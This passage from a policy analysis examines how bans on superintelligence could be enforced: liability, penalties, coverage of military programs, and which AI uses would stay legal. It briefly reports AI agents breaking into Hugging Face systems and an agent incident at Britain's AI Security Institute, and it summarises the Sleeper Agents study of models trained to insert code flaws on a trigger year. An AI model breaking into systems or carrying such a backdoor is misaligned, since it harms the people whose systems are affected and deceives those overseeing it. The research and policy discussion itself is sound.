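Some of these penalties are possible without a ban. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

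The case will test the argument that nobody can predict what a model will do, which developers would also use against a ban. In a negligence case, the state has to show that the company should have foreseen an attack of this kind and taken reasonable care to prevent it, even if the company did not expect this particular attack. After one such incident, a company will find it harder to argue that the next was unforeseeable. Existing criminal law is less useful because the main federal hacking offenses require intentional access without permission, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI intended such access.

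However, California sued over the break-in four months after it happened, and nothing in the suit makes building a more powerful model unlawful. Civil liability can influence the company's decision to build one only if the company expects to pay for the harm.

Civil liability works well as long as the company can afford to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $500 million, or 1% of the expected harm. If the harm were human extinction, the company would pay nothing, because nobody would be left to sue.

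In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts could partly solve this problem by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents, to make up for the liability that a company could never pay after a disaster. If the company in the example had a 10% chance of a smaller accident, the punitive damages for that accident would have to be about $495 billion. American courts would not allow anything close to that. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so an accident that did $10 million of damage would usually support less than $100 million in punitive damages.

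Legislators could require developers to carry insurance, which would at least give insurers a reason to inspect their safeguards. They could also make developers liable for serious harm even if they had been careful, as American courts already do for people who use explosives. These rules would suit the less powerful systems that a ban leaves legal. They would be a poor substitute for the ban if its sponsors are right that superintelligence could cause human extinction, because they depend on people surviving to claim compensation.

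### Whether harsh penalties would silence developers

A company that unexpectedly finds a forbidden ability in its model should report it immediately, but a 20-year sentence gives its managers a strong reason to keep quiet. The problem is worse under the American bill, which would make it illegal even to possess a system with a precursor trait, so a developer could be breaking the law as soon as the test results arrived.

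ControlAI's draft would have ministers create a self-reporting system for accidents, so that fear of prosecution does not deter people from coming forward. The system would protect only those who had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offense. This keeps reckless companies from gaining immunity by reporting an accident, but it also gives them no reason to report one, and the state most needs to know about their accidents. Sanders and Casar's summary does not mention leniency.

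Aviation has a similar system. American pilots who unintentionally break a flight rule can report it to NASA within ten days, and the Federal Aviation Administration will usually waive the penalty. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. An AI law could give developers a similar period to report an unexpected ability, provided they stopped training and sealed the model.

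For companies that were more at fault, the law could offer a reduced sentence instead of immunity. The size of the reduction needed depends on the chance of detection. If an executive faces 20 years and expects a 30% chance of being caught, the expected sentence for staying silent is six years, so the sentence after confessing has to be shorter than that. Better inspections would therefore let the state offer a smaller reduction. Under the British draft, someone already facing life in prison risks only two more years by destroying the records. Parliament could give people in that position a reason to keep the evidence by making concealment a much more serious offense and guaranteeing a shorter sentence to anyone who hands the records over.

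## Government and military programs

Prison and dissolution may deter people and companies, but these penalties cannot be used against the Pentagon. The bans may not even apply to it. According to the summary from Sanders and Casar, their ban covers any "person or entity". The summary does not mention federal agencies, the armed forces or their contractors. American and British courts start by assuming that general words like these exclude the government.

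### Whether a "person" includes the government

In the leading American case, *Return Mail, Inc. v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that a federal agency is not a "person" under a statute unless something in the law affirmatively shows that Congress meant to include it. The company Return Mail had accused the Postal Service of using its patented method for handling undeliverable mail. The Postal Service asked a patent board to cancel the patent under a law that lets a "person" make that request, and the Court held that it could not. The Court relied partly on the Dictionary Act, which supplies default definitions for federal statutes. The Act's definition of "person" includes individuals, companies and partnerships, but not the federal government.

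The word "entity" makes the Sanders–Casar ban more likely to cover government agencies. Since "person" already includes companies, a judge might conclude that Congress added "entity" to cover something more. Government lawyers would reply that the penalties only make sense for private offenders, and that members of Congress name the Pentagon when they want to restrict it. For example, Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would require a human commander to have the final say over autonomous weapons, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*. Both bills would limit how the military uses AI but still let the military build more capable systems.

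Officials are individuals, so they can count as persons even when their agency does not. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court held that a law against wiretapping by any "person" applied to federal agents. But government lawyers sometimes read criminal laws more narrowly. In 2010 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that a statute against killing Americans abroad did not forbid a strike on Anwar al-Awlaki, an American member of al-Qaeda, because the statute did not cover killings the government had lawfully authorized. The same office would probably advise the Pentagon on superintelligence. Federal prosecutors also work for the Justice Department, so they would be unlikely to challenge the office's advice.

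Congress can specify in one sentence that a ban's penalties apply to federal agencies, as it did for hazardous waste. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine the department for past pollution at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly allowed such fines. Within six months Congress changed the waste law's definition of "person" to include every federal department and agency.

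In British law, similarly, a statute binds the Crown, here meaning ministers, their departments and the armed forces, only through express words or "necessary implication". In *R (on the application of Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017), a non-smoking prisoner wanted to report breaches of the smoking ban in his prison. The UK Supreme Court held unanimously, "with considerable reluctance", that the ban did not apply to Crown premises. Another part of the Act containing the ban expressly bound the Crown, so the omission of such wording from the part on smoking looked deliberate.

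ControlAI's draft has the same pattern. The parts that create the main offenses and restrict precursors each include the sentence "This Part binds the Crown." The enforcement part, which contains the penalties, inspections, suspension notices and whistleblower rules, has no such sentence. A court that followed *Black* would probably conclude that the Ministry of Defence must not build a superintelligence but need not admit inspectors to check. The government's critics could argue that exempting it from enforcement would defeat an important purpose of the law, which can be enough for a court to find that the Crown is bound by necessary implication. But the judges in *Black* also considered what the government could do voluntarily, and ministers can order their own departments to comply.

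There are reasons to keep ordinary inspectors out of some government buildings. In a commentary on *Black*, the barristers' chambers 6KBW gives the example of local officials turning up at a high-security prison and demanding to look around. The Food Safety Act 1990 deals with this problem more neatly than ControlAI's draft. Under the Act, a minister can exclude inspectors from a particular site by certifying that national security requires it. Courts cannot convict the Crown under the Act, but they can declare the Crown's conduct unlawful, and civil servants are liable like anyone else.

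| Proposal | Government agencies | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Uncertain, because the summary covers any "person or entity" | Covered, though they might argue that the government authorized their work |
| British draft | Bound by the main offenses, but probably not by inspections or penalties | Covered |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Probably not covered | Probably covered if they supply a system to an agency |

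The Hawley–Blumenthal duties apply to a "person" who develops an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", according to US Congress. A government agency that built a model for its own use would probably not count as a "person" or be developing the model for commerce.

The British draft has no exemption for defense, so its offenses would greatly affect military work. They would forbid GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, from working to materially improve an AI system's ability to break into networks independently. The Ministry of Defence would face the same restriction on AI that needs little human direction to design armed drones. Ministers are unlikely to accept these limits and would probably ask Parliament for an exemption.

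### What the Pentagon is preparing for

In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) defined AGI as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary used almost the same words to define what they would ban. The steering committee was to plan how the Pentagon would adopt AGI systems and pay for them, possibly through purchase commitments and loan guarantees.

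Rounds's bill stayed in committee, but Congress put a revised version into the annual defense bill, which became law on December 18, 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) contains the final text. The steering committee's new name leaves out AGI, but the committee must still write a policy for systems that "approach or achieve" it. Congress dropped the loan guarantees and added an assessment of how humans could override the AI. The Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and the country's second-ranking military officer lead the steering committee, which must report by January 31, 2027, and whose mandate ends in December 2027.

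The law tells the committee to plan for adopting advanced AI and defending against it, but does not order the Pentagon to build AGI. In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan proposed going further. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI. Harrigan is also a sponsor of the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, so he wants the government both to measure automated AI research and to consider a project that might depend on it.

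For now, the Pentagon mostly buys AI from private companies. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later set up a task force to speed up adoption, and that task force already works with units such as the 82nd Airborne Division (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*). As long as the Pentagon depends on these companies, a ban that binds them also limits the AI it can get.

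The Pentagon also has a lot of influence over its suppliers. In early 2026 Anthropic objected that the government's rules left loopholes for mass surveillance and for lethal decisions made without a human. NBC News reported that Trump then gave federal agencies six months to stop using the company's models, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. A developer that refused to help with a secret project might be treated similarly.

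The White House prefers cooperation with the industry to regulation. On September 29, 2026, it announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six leading developers joined the accord, and the director of national intelligence may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). That would give a senior intelligence official a role in supervising companies that also supply the intelligence agencies.

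The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Roll Call reported that Trump told the United Nations the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake". The Pentagon has renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office without changing its mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). A law that cut off money for "super intelligence" could therefore defund ordinary AI software, such as programs that sort invoices. Congress would have to define the term every time it used it.

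### Nationalization

Nationalization means the government takes ownership of a company or its most important assets. It is one of the options that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy study. Nationalization could support a ban, because the government would have fewer projects to watch and could stop them without a trial. It could also defeat the ban if the government took over a company's project and continued it in secret.

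The closest precedent for nationalization is nuclear energy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all the material that could fuel a bomb or a reactor, and private companies could not own reactors until 1954. This kept private companies from controlling the technology while the government built thousands of weapons. If Congress wants nationalization to prevent superintelligence, the law also has to forbid the government from developing it.

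A president could not easily nationalize a company without Congress. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to avert a strike, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. The government might pay less if a ban came first, since a model that nobody may lawfully use has little market value. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Court held that Kansas owed a brewer nothing when its prohibition law made his brewery nearly worthless.

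### How a secret program might come to light

Suppose Congress has passed a ban that clearly covers federal agencies, but an intelligence agency within the Pentagon pays a contractor to train a forbidden model. The training run uses 2,900 H100s in a data center on an air base and takes about 100 days. Only people on a short list are allowed to know about it.

The chip register might provide the first clue to a secret government program, because Nvidia's records would show who bought the chips. Barnett warns that governments might not let trackers count chips in sensitive military data centers, and might stockpile chips before a ban takes effect. He adds that few researchers can advance the most capable models, so a government might struggle to recruit them unnoticed. If twenty well-known researchers left a company and stopped publishing, their colleagues would probably wonder where they had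 gone.

Congress can also ban spending on a project, since the Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. But the project could be hard to notice, because $90 million of chips is less than a thousandth of annual U.S. intelligence spending and the agency could describe the work as data analysis. In 2003 Congress cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon program to search personal records for signs of terrorism. Journalists reported three years later that parts of it had continued at the National Security Agency under other names. A spending ban therefore has to describe the forbidden work instead of naming a program. It should also cover money from outside the budget, because in the 1980s White House staff got around a ban on aid to Nicaraguan rebels by using the proceeds of secret arms sales to Iran.

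The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog, could investigate a tip about the project. But the secretary of defense can stop an investigation into intelligence matters to protect national security, as long as Congress learns of it within 30 days. Inspectors general are also easy to remove in practice. President Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the required notice. A judge later ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate them.

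The Pentagon also has few specialist AI staff. The office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The defense law that created the steering committee also requires a team to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems by 2028 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*), a deadline that leaves time for many successive 100-day training runs.

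Congress's intelligence committees have a legal right to be "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and other committees oversee defense. But for the most secret defense programs, the Pentagon may brief only the leading Republican and Democrat on each defense committee. Those members usually can't consult outside experts, so they might hear about a planning tool and not know to ask how many computing operations its training took. Congress could require every such briefing to include a project's training compute and its results on the precursor tests.

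Inspectors with security clearances could check those figures. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that Congress created in 1988, already stations inspectors at nuclear weapons sites. It can make recommendations to the energy secretary, but it cannot order a site to stop work. Inspectors of AI programs would need that power, because a 100-day training run could end while the secretary was still considering a recommendation.

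The contractor's engineers may know more than anyone else. Employees and contractors of American intelligence agencies can take a classified complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine for several weeks because the Office of Legal Counsel had advised that it did not qualify. A better law would let the person who complained go directly to cleared committee staff if the deadline passed.

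British employees would have less protection. ControlAI's draft would extend the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 to people who report violations, but that Act does not cover the armed forces or the intelligence services. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for intelligence staff to disclose their work without authority, and the House of Lords held in *R v Shayler* (2002) that acting in the public interest is not a defense. The whistleblower rules should therefore explicitly cover the intelligence services and override the 1989 Act for reports to an approved body.

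Even if someone exposed the program, a conviction would be difficult to obtain. The contractor is a "person" and could face charges, but it would argue that the government had approved the work. In *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction* (1940), the Supreme Court held that a contractor was not liable for damage caused by work that the government had validly authorized. That case was about civil damages, and no official can validly authorize what Congress has forbidden. But the contractor could still argue that it had reasonably relied on official approval.

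Prosecutors might also have to choose between revealing secrets and dropping the case. In 1989 a judge dismissed charges against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief involved in the Iran affair, because the attorney general refused to release classified information that Fernandez needed for his defense. Congress should therefore not rely on trials to stop a secret program. It could instead require a military data center's power or network connection to shut off when inspectors with security clearances report an unauthorized run, unless a judge with a clearance quickly overrules them.

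### What happened with biological weapons

The United States made developing biological weapons a federal crime in 1990, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. The law exempts work with germs for "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes", so the government can grow anthrax to test a vaccine. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the law implements, also limits this work to types and quantities of germs that such purposes justify.

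The exemption is hard to police because defensive research can look much like offensive research. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had paid a contractor, Battelle, to build and test germ-free copies of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how well the weapon would work. Officials disagreed about whether the project complied with the treaty. It was probably a sincere attempt to understand a threat, but outsiders couldn't verify that while the project was secret.

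The Soviet Union broke the convention on a much larger scale. It signed in 1972 and then expanded its weapons program through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The convention did not provide for routine inspections, and Western governments learned how big the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted to the program in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

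The American law shows that a state can forbid a weapon and still study how to defend against it. The Soviet program shows that a prohibition does little without inspections. A secret AI program would need far fewer people than Biopreparat did, so it would have fewer potential defectors. The treaty's limit on quantities is harder to apply to AI. A laboratory can test a vaccine with a few grams of anthrax, far less than a weapon would need, but there is no safe amount of superintelligence, because people can copy a single complete model. An agency could study weaker models instead, as researchers sometimes substitute a less dangerous germ for the one they want to understand.

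### The arguments for and against an exemption

The best argument for a national security exemption is that a government cannot defend against something it does not understand. American agencies may need to recognize a foreign superintelligence project, predict what its system could do, and protect networks against it. The Pentagon's steering committee already has to develop "counter-artificial intelligence strategies". Some of this work would require models with forbidden traits, since the easiest way to find out whether an AI agent can break into a network is to build the agent and test it. A military laboratory could also guard a dangerous model better than a company could. And if other states continued their programs, an American president might ignore a ban that left the country defenseless.

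The case against an exemption starts with the sponsors' main claim, that nobody could control a superintelligence. If they are right, an exempt military program would create the same danger as a company's, with more money and fewer outsiders to notice mistakes. Government laboratories make such mistakes too, as the incident with agents at Britain's AI Security Institute showed. If the sponsors are wrong and officials could control the system, a handful of people would have enormous power over everyone else, including the legislators who granted the exemption.

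If five projects each have an independent 10% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. A ban that exempts one military project reduces the risk to 10%. But if the exemption persuades two rival states to continue their own projects, the risk is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. It would be higher if secrecy made each project more dangerous. Private developers might also seek military contracts to continue their work, and the exemption would then cover much of the industry.

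Defense is a much stronger reason to allow precursors than to allow superintelligence. To protect a network, an agency may need a model that can attack one, but it does not need a model that outperforms people in most fields or could overpower the state. Congress could therefore apply the ban on superintelligence to every agency and contractor, and license particular defensive projects that involve a precursor trait. Each license would state the project's purpose, cap the training compute and give cleared inspectors access. Automated AI research should not qualify, because it is the trait most likely to lead to superintelligence.

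The licenses would also need to expire, and a president should not be able to renew them alone. The hazardous waste law lets the president exempt a federal site for a year at a time if this is in the "paramount interest of the United States". In the 1990s, workers from the secret air base at Groom Lake, Nevada, sued the government because they believed burning waste there had made them ill. Federal environmental inspectors visited the base, but President Clinton exempted it from disclosing what they found, and his successors kept renewing the exemption. Congress could prevent presidents from renewing AI licenses this way by requiring the intelligence and armed services committees to vote to recommend each renewal, and Congress to then approve it in a short act with a classified annex.

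## What would stay legal

Most people and companies will never train a large model, so a ban would affect them mainly by determining which AI tools they could still use, buy and adapt. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave today's AI industry legal until a developer approached superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar bill adds a pause on advanced AI and a ban on systems with precursor traits. MIRI's draft treaty, applied as domestic law, would limit training and research but let people keep the models they already have.

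| Activity | Ban on superintelligence alone | Sanders–Casar bill | MIRI's rules applied at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using existing models | Legal | Legal unless the model has a precursor trait | Legal, with large clusters under monitoring |
| Selling access to them | Legal | The same, but advanced AI needs a charter after the pause | Legal from monitored data centers |
| Post-training them | Legal if the result is not superintelligence | Unclear for models already above 10^25 operations | Banned above 10^23 operations |
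| Training small models | Legal | Legal below 10^25 operations, unless a precursor trait appears | Unrestricted below 10^22 operations, with approval needed up to 10^24 |
| Training large specialized models | Legal | Paused from 10^25 operations, then a charter | Banned above 10^24 operations, unless the law exempts narrow uses |
| Safety research | Legal | Legal, but possessing a model with a precursor trait is not | Legal if it does not advance general capabilities |
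| Releasing open weights | Legal | Needs approval for advanced AI, and illegal with a precursor trait | Existing releases stay usable, and officials could set conditions for new ones |
| Making chips | Legal | Legal, with possible export controls | Legal, but the state tracks every chip and restricts better designs |

ControlAI's British draft falls between the first two designs, because it adds precursor offenses to a ban without pausing models above a certain size.

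### Existing models and open weights

Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current AI, so their compute limits apply only to new training. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, five times their limit. Training it again would be illegal, but anyone with a copy could keep running it.

Users would be less sure what they could keep using under the Sanders–Casar bill. The pause restricts development, so a law firm could presumably keep using an assistant that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. But if a court agreed with Reason that today's leading models already have precursor traits, the firm's provider would have to withdraw the assistant, and anyone who kept an open-weight copy at home would be committing a crime.

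Congress could exempt models that existed before the law. In 1986 it banned civilians from acquiring newly made machine guns but let owners keep and sell those already registered. That worked because the number of registered guns could not grow. People can copy a model without limit and retrain the copies, so an exemption for existing models would also need a limit on post-training.

New open-weight releases are easier to classify. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, as posted on congress.wiki, counts "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system" as deployment, so a developer would have to comply with the testing program before releasing one. The Sanders–Casar bill presumably treats publishing weights as deployment too.

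Stan reports that any company that sells advanced AI would need a charter after the pause, but it is less clear who counts as a seller. OpenAI would plainly need a charter to sell access to its latest model. A travel website that pays OpenAI for using the model to answer customers' questions might need one too, unless the law requires a charter only from whoever controls the model's weights.

### Models for proteins and other narrow subjects

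Supporters of a ban want to spare AI like AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind built to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The company trained it in about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips, using roughly 3 × 10^21 operations. That is less than a third of the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval, and about one three-thousandth of the Sanders–Casar threshold.

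AlphaFold cannot hold a conversation, so it would not meet any test of general ability either. It could still fall under the American list of precursors, which includes the capacity to "uplift" the design of biological weapons, because a tool that predicts protein shapes could in principle help someone design a toxin. Unless the law sets a minimum for "uplift", a prosecutor could argue that slight help is enough. The British draft is clearer because it counts a weapons skill only if the system can exercise it "independently", without a person directing the important steps. AlphaFold handles one question at a time and a scientist does the rest, so it would be lawful under that draft.

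Some newer biological models are large enough that compute limits could affect them. In 2024 the start-up EvolutionaryScale used about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train ESM3, a model that learned from billions of natural proteins and then designed a new fluorescent one. That amount of compute is far below the American threshold but 7% above the limit in MIRI's draft. Barnett, whose plan builds on that draft, thinks the law should permit some training runs "aimed at narrow, safe domains". An official could judge whether a model is narrow from its training data and what it can produce, then test the finished model for unexpected general abilities.

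A narrow model can still be dangerous. When the Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a large model of DNA, it excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data so that the model would be less useful for making such viruses. An exemption for biology should require precautions like this one.

The Sanders–Casar pause depends only on training compute, so a drug-design model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would have to wait for a charter just as a chatbot would. Congress would have to write an exemption into the bill to avoid this.

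### A system that proves theorems

Mathematics is harder to protect with an exemption for specialized models, because the best systems are no longer specialized. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google reached gold. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved the exponential time hypothesis in late October 2026. The hypothesis says that the time a computer needs to solve certain logic problems must grow exponentially with their size.

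Whether a theorem-proving system stays legal depends largely on what else it can do. A program that accepts only formal statements and returns only formal proofs cannot send an email or attack a network. It would be legal under a ban that covers only superintelligence, and probably under the British draft. A general model with the same mathematical skill can also write software and plan experiments, so it is much more likely to have a precursor trait.

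The American wording leaves some doubt about whether even the narrow program would be legal. The list covers the capacity to "greatly accelerate" AI research, and a new proof might show how to train models faster. A court would probably want evidence that the program had greatly accelerated research or was likely to, but the law could remove the doubt by exempting systems that produce only proofs.

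Under MIRI's rules, mathematicians could keep using today's models but would not get more capable general ones. Any new narrow prover would have to fit within the compute limits.

### A coding agent at an AI laboratory

The same coding agent might repair payroll software at a bank and develop training methods at an AI company. The American precursor test depends on what a system can do, so if the agent could automate AI research, the bank would break the law even by using it for payroll. The British offense of working on an accelerant depends on the activity, so the bank would not commit it. The AI company's liability for that offense would depend on whether a person had specified or approved the aims and methods before each important stage.

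According to AISI, agents at AI companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. This looks lawful under the British draft as long as people choose the experiments. In some projects, agents also propose and test ideas, which could be an offense if nobody approves the ideas first. GovAI reports that OpenAI's systems now routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, so an agent might do a lot of work between approvals. To stay within the law, a company would need records of who approved each stage and what they had read.

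MIRI's limits on research would apply whether a person or an AI agent did the work, but agents could still legally do other jobs. Casar's narrower bill against recursive self-improvement would target agents that do this research and could leave most other activities legal. Reason reports that Casar thinks the bill might even attract Republican support.

### An existing model with new reinforcement learning

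A developer can greatly improve an existing model without another large training run. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had created R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to its existing V3 model, using about 101,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, that comes to

101,000 × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.5 × 10^23 operations,

less than 5% of what V3 had taken. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

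A ban on superintelligence alone would have permitted this training. The Sanders–Casar threshold would have permitted it too, because V3 and the reinforcement learning together took less than half of 10^25 operations. MIRI's limit of 10^23 operations for post-training would have blocked the reinforcement learning, but only narrowly. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, developers could achieve the same gain within that limit about three months later.

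The limit would still leave plenty of room to adapt models for ordinary uses. In reinforcement learning, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter to write each token and six more to learn from it, or 8 × 10^11 operations per token. The limit therefore allows about 125 billion tokens, enough for about 12 million practice attempts of 10,000 tokens each. Training a model to follow a hospital's record-keeping rules would take a tiny fraction of that.

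The American bill is harder to apply to small changes in large models. If a system counts as advanced AI because it took 10^25 operations to train, every later version of it may count too. Read literally, a pause on development would forbid a company from fixing an assistant that helps with cyberattacks, even if the fix took only an afternoon of post-training. Congress could exempt post-training below a small limit and let companies correct dangerous behavior immediately, provided they reported the change afterward.

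### Safety research and safe harbors

Studying dangerous behavior sometimes requires building a model that has it. In the 2024 experiment *Sleeper Agents*, researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. The result was a useful warning, but Roll Call lists the capacity to deceive humans among the American precursor traits. Without an exemption, possessing even a small model of this kind for research would be a crime.

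A safe harbor would solve this by guaranteeing that people who meet certain conditions do not commit an offense. For safety research, the conditions might be to register the experiment, keep the model offline, stay below a compute limit, and delete or hand over the weights at the end. Outside evaluators would need a similar rule, because they could not test models for forbidden abilities if it were illegal to possess a model that had them.

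ControlAI's draft has no general safe harbor for research. It rules out good intentions as a defense, as well as the claim that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". A cancer researcher who deliberately gave a laboratory agent the skill to break into networks could not cite the cancer research as a defense. This prevents developers from using a worthy goal as an excuse, but it could also deter researchers whose agents might gain such a skill by accident.

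The draft limits the precautions that ministers can impose. The burden on a developer would have to be proportionate to the risk, and ministers would have to explain why the rules restrict no more than necessary. These limits would help a small company that makes a chatbot for booking appointments. They would not protect anyone from prosecution for the main offenses, so Parliament might want to let developers ask for a binding ruling before starting a project.

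### Whether useful abilities can be separated from general ones

Casar and ControlAI have both said that beneficial AI would survive a ban. Casar has spoken of medical breakthroughs, and in its campaign statement for British parliamentarians, ControlAI praises specialized AI that advances science and medicine. AlphaFold supports this claim, since it helps biologists enormously but can do little else.

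The main objection is that useful abilities often come from the same training as general ones. A model that learns to predict all kinds of text picks up medicine, law and programming together. Companies have tried training models for one field instead. In 2023 Bloomberg built a model with 50 billion parameters, using financial documents for about half of its training data. Other researchers soon found that GPT-4, which OpenAI had not designed for finance, outperformed it on several financial tasks.

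An ordinary programming assistant shares many of its skills with a hacking tool. ControlAI's draft addresses this overlap by requiring developers to manage abilities that could produce "transferable gains" in a precursor skill, and to avoid rewarding behavior that contributes to such a skill. Strict regulations could therefore prevent developers from improving ordinary programming assistants.

The assurances are therefore most convincing for tasks with narrow data and narrow answers, such as predicting protein shapes, forecasting the weather or reading medical scans. They are much less convincing for a medical assistant that reads new research, talks to patients and plans their treatment. People could keep using existing assistants of that kind where the law allowed it, but developers might not be able to build much better ones.

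In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that a permanent ban on research into superhuman AI is too broad, though he supports an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause. He prefers wording from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Aguirre would let developers keep working on narrow tools and on systems well below the current frontier in programming, cyberattack skills and autonomy. Developers could build more capable systems only after convincing an independent authority that they could control those systems.

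That approach would protect a wider range of useful AI than an exemption for specialized models, because a modest general assistant would qualify too. It would also give companies a reason to invest in safety, since success would let them build more. But "significantly below the current frontier" is hard to apply while the frontier keeps moving. A law would have to compare models with the frontier as it stood on a particular date, or each new model would make a slightly weaker one lawful.

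### What a halt would cost

Supporters of a halt can reply that people have used only a small part of what existing models can do. The history of electricity gives this some support. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery around 1900, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories. Companies could spend years reorganizing their work around today's models. However, electric motors kept improving during those decades, whereas a halt would stop the most capable AI models from improving.

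Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up beneficial AI capabilities and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. Nobody knows how large the loss would be, and estimates depend on how much new models would have added to economic growth. As a rough example, suppose they would have added half a percentage point to American growth each year. After ten years of a halt, output would be about 5% lower than otherwise. The losses over the decade would add up to 27.5% of a year's output (0.5 + 1 + ... + 5), or about $8 trillion in an economy of $30 trillion.

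If new models would also have prevented 1% of the country's roughly three million deaths a year, a ten-year halt would lead to 300,000 additional deaths. American regulators value preventing one death at around $13 million, so these deaths would add about $4 trillion and bring the total to $12 trillion.

By the same measure, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $4,400 trillion. The halt would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by

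12 / 4,400 ≈ 0.3 percentage points.

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. On that estimate, a halt would be justified even if it removed only a thirtieth of the risk. Someone who put the chance at one in 10,000 would reject a halt, because even removing the whole risk would not outweigh the halt's drawbacks. The calculation also assumes that a halt in one country would reduce the risk, which depends on what other countries do.

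A two-year pause would give up far fewer benefits than a ten-year halt, if development caught up afterward. A permanent ban on superintelligence alone might give up almost nothing at first, since no such system exists, but it could eventually give up the most if superintelligence turned out to be both possible and safe.

### If an existing model turned out to be dangerous

If companies can get much more out of existing models with better tools and longer reasoning, criminals and careless developers may be able to as well. Barnett would permit inference on existing models only because he does not consider any of them catastrophically dangerous. He defines such a model as one that could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to develop another that could, or become capable of either after modification.

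Permission to use existing models depends on all of them being safe, because the state can control training much more easily than use. A country with two million AI chips could have at most 200 clusters of 10,000 chips, but up to 250,000 groups of eight. If eight chips were enough to run a dangerous model, inspectors would have to consider every group.

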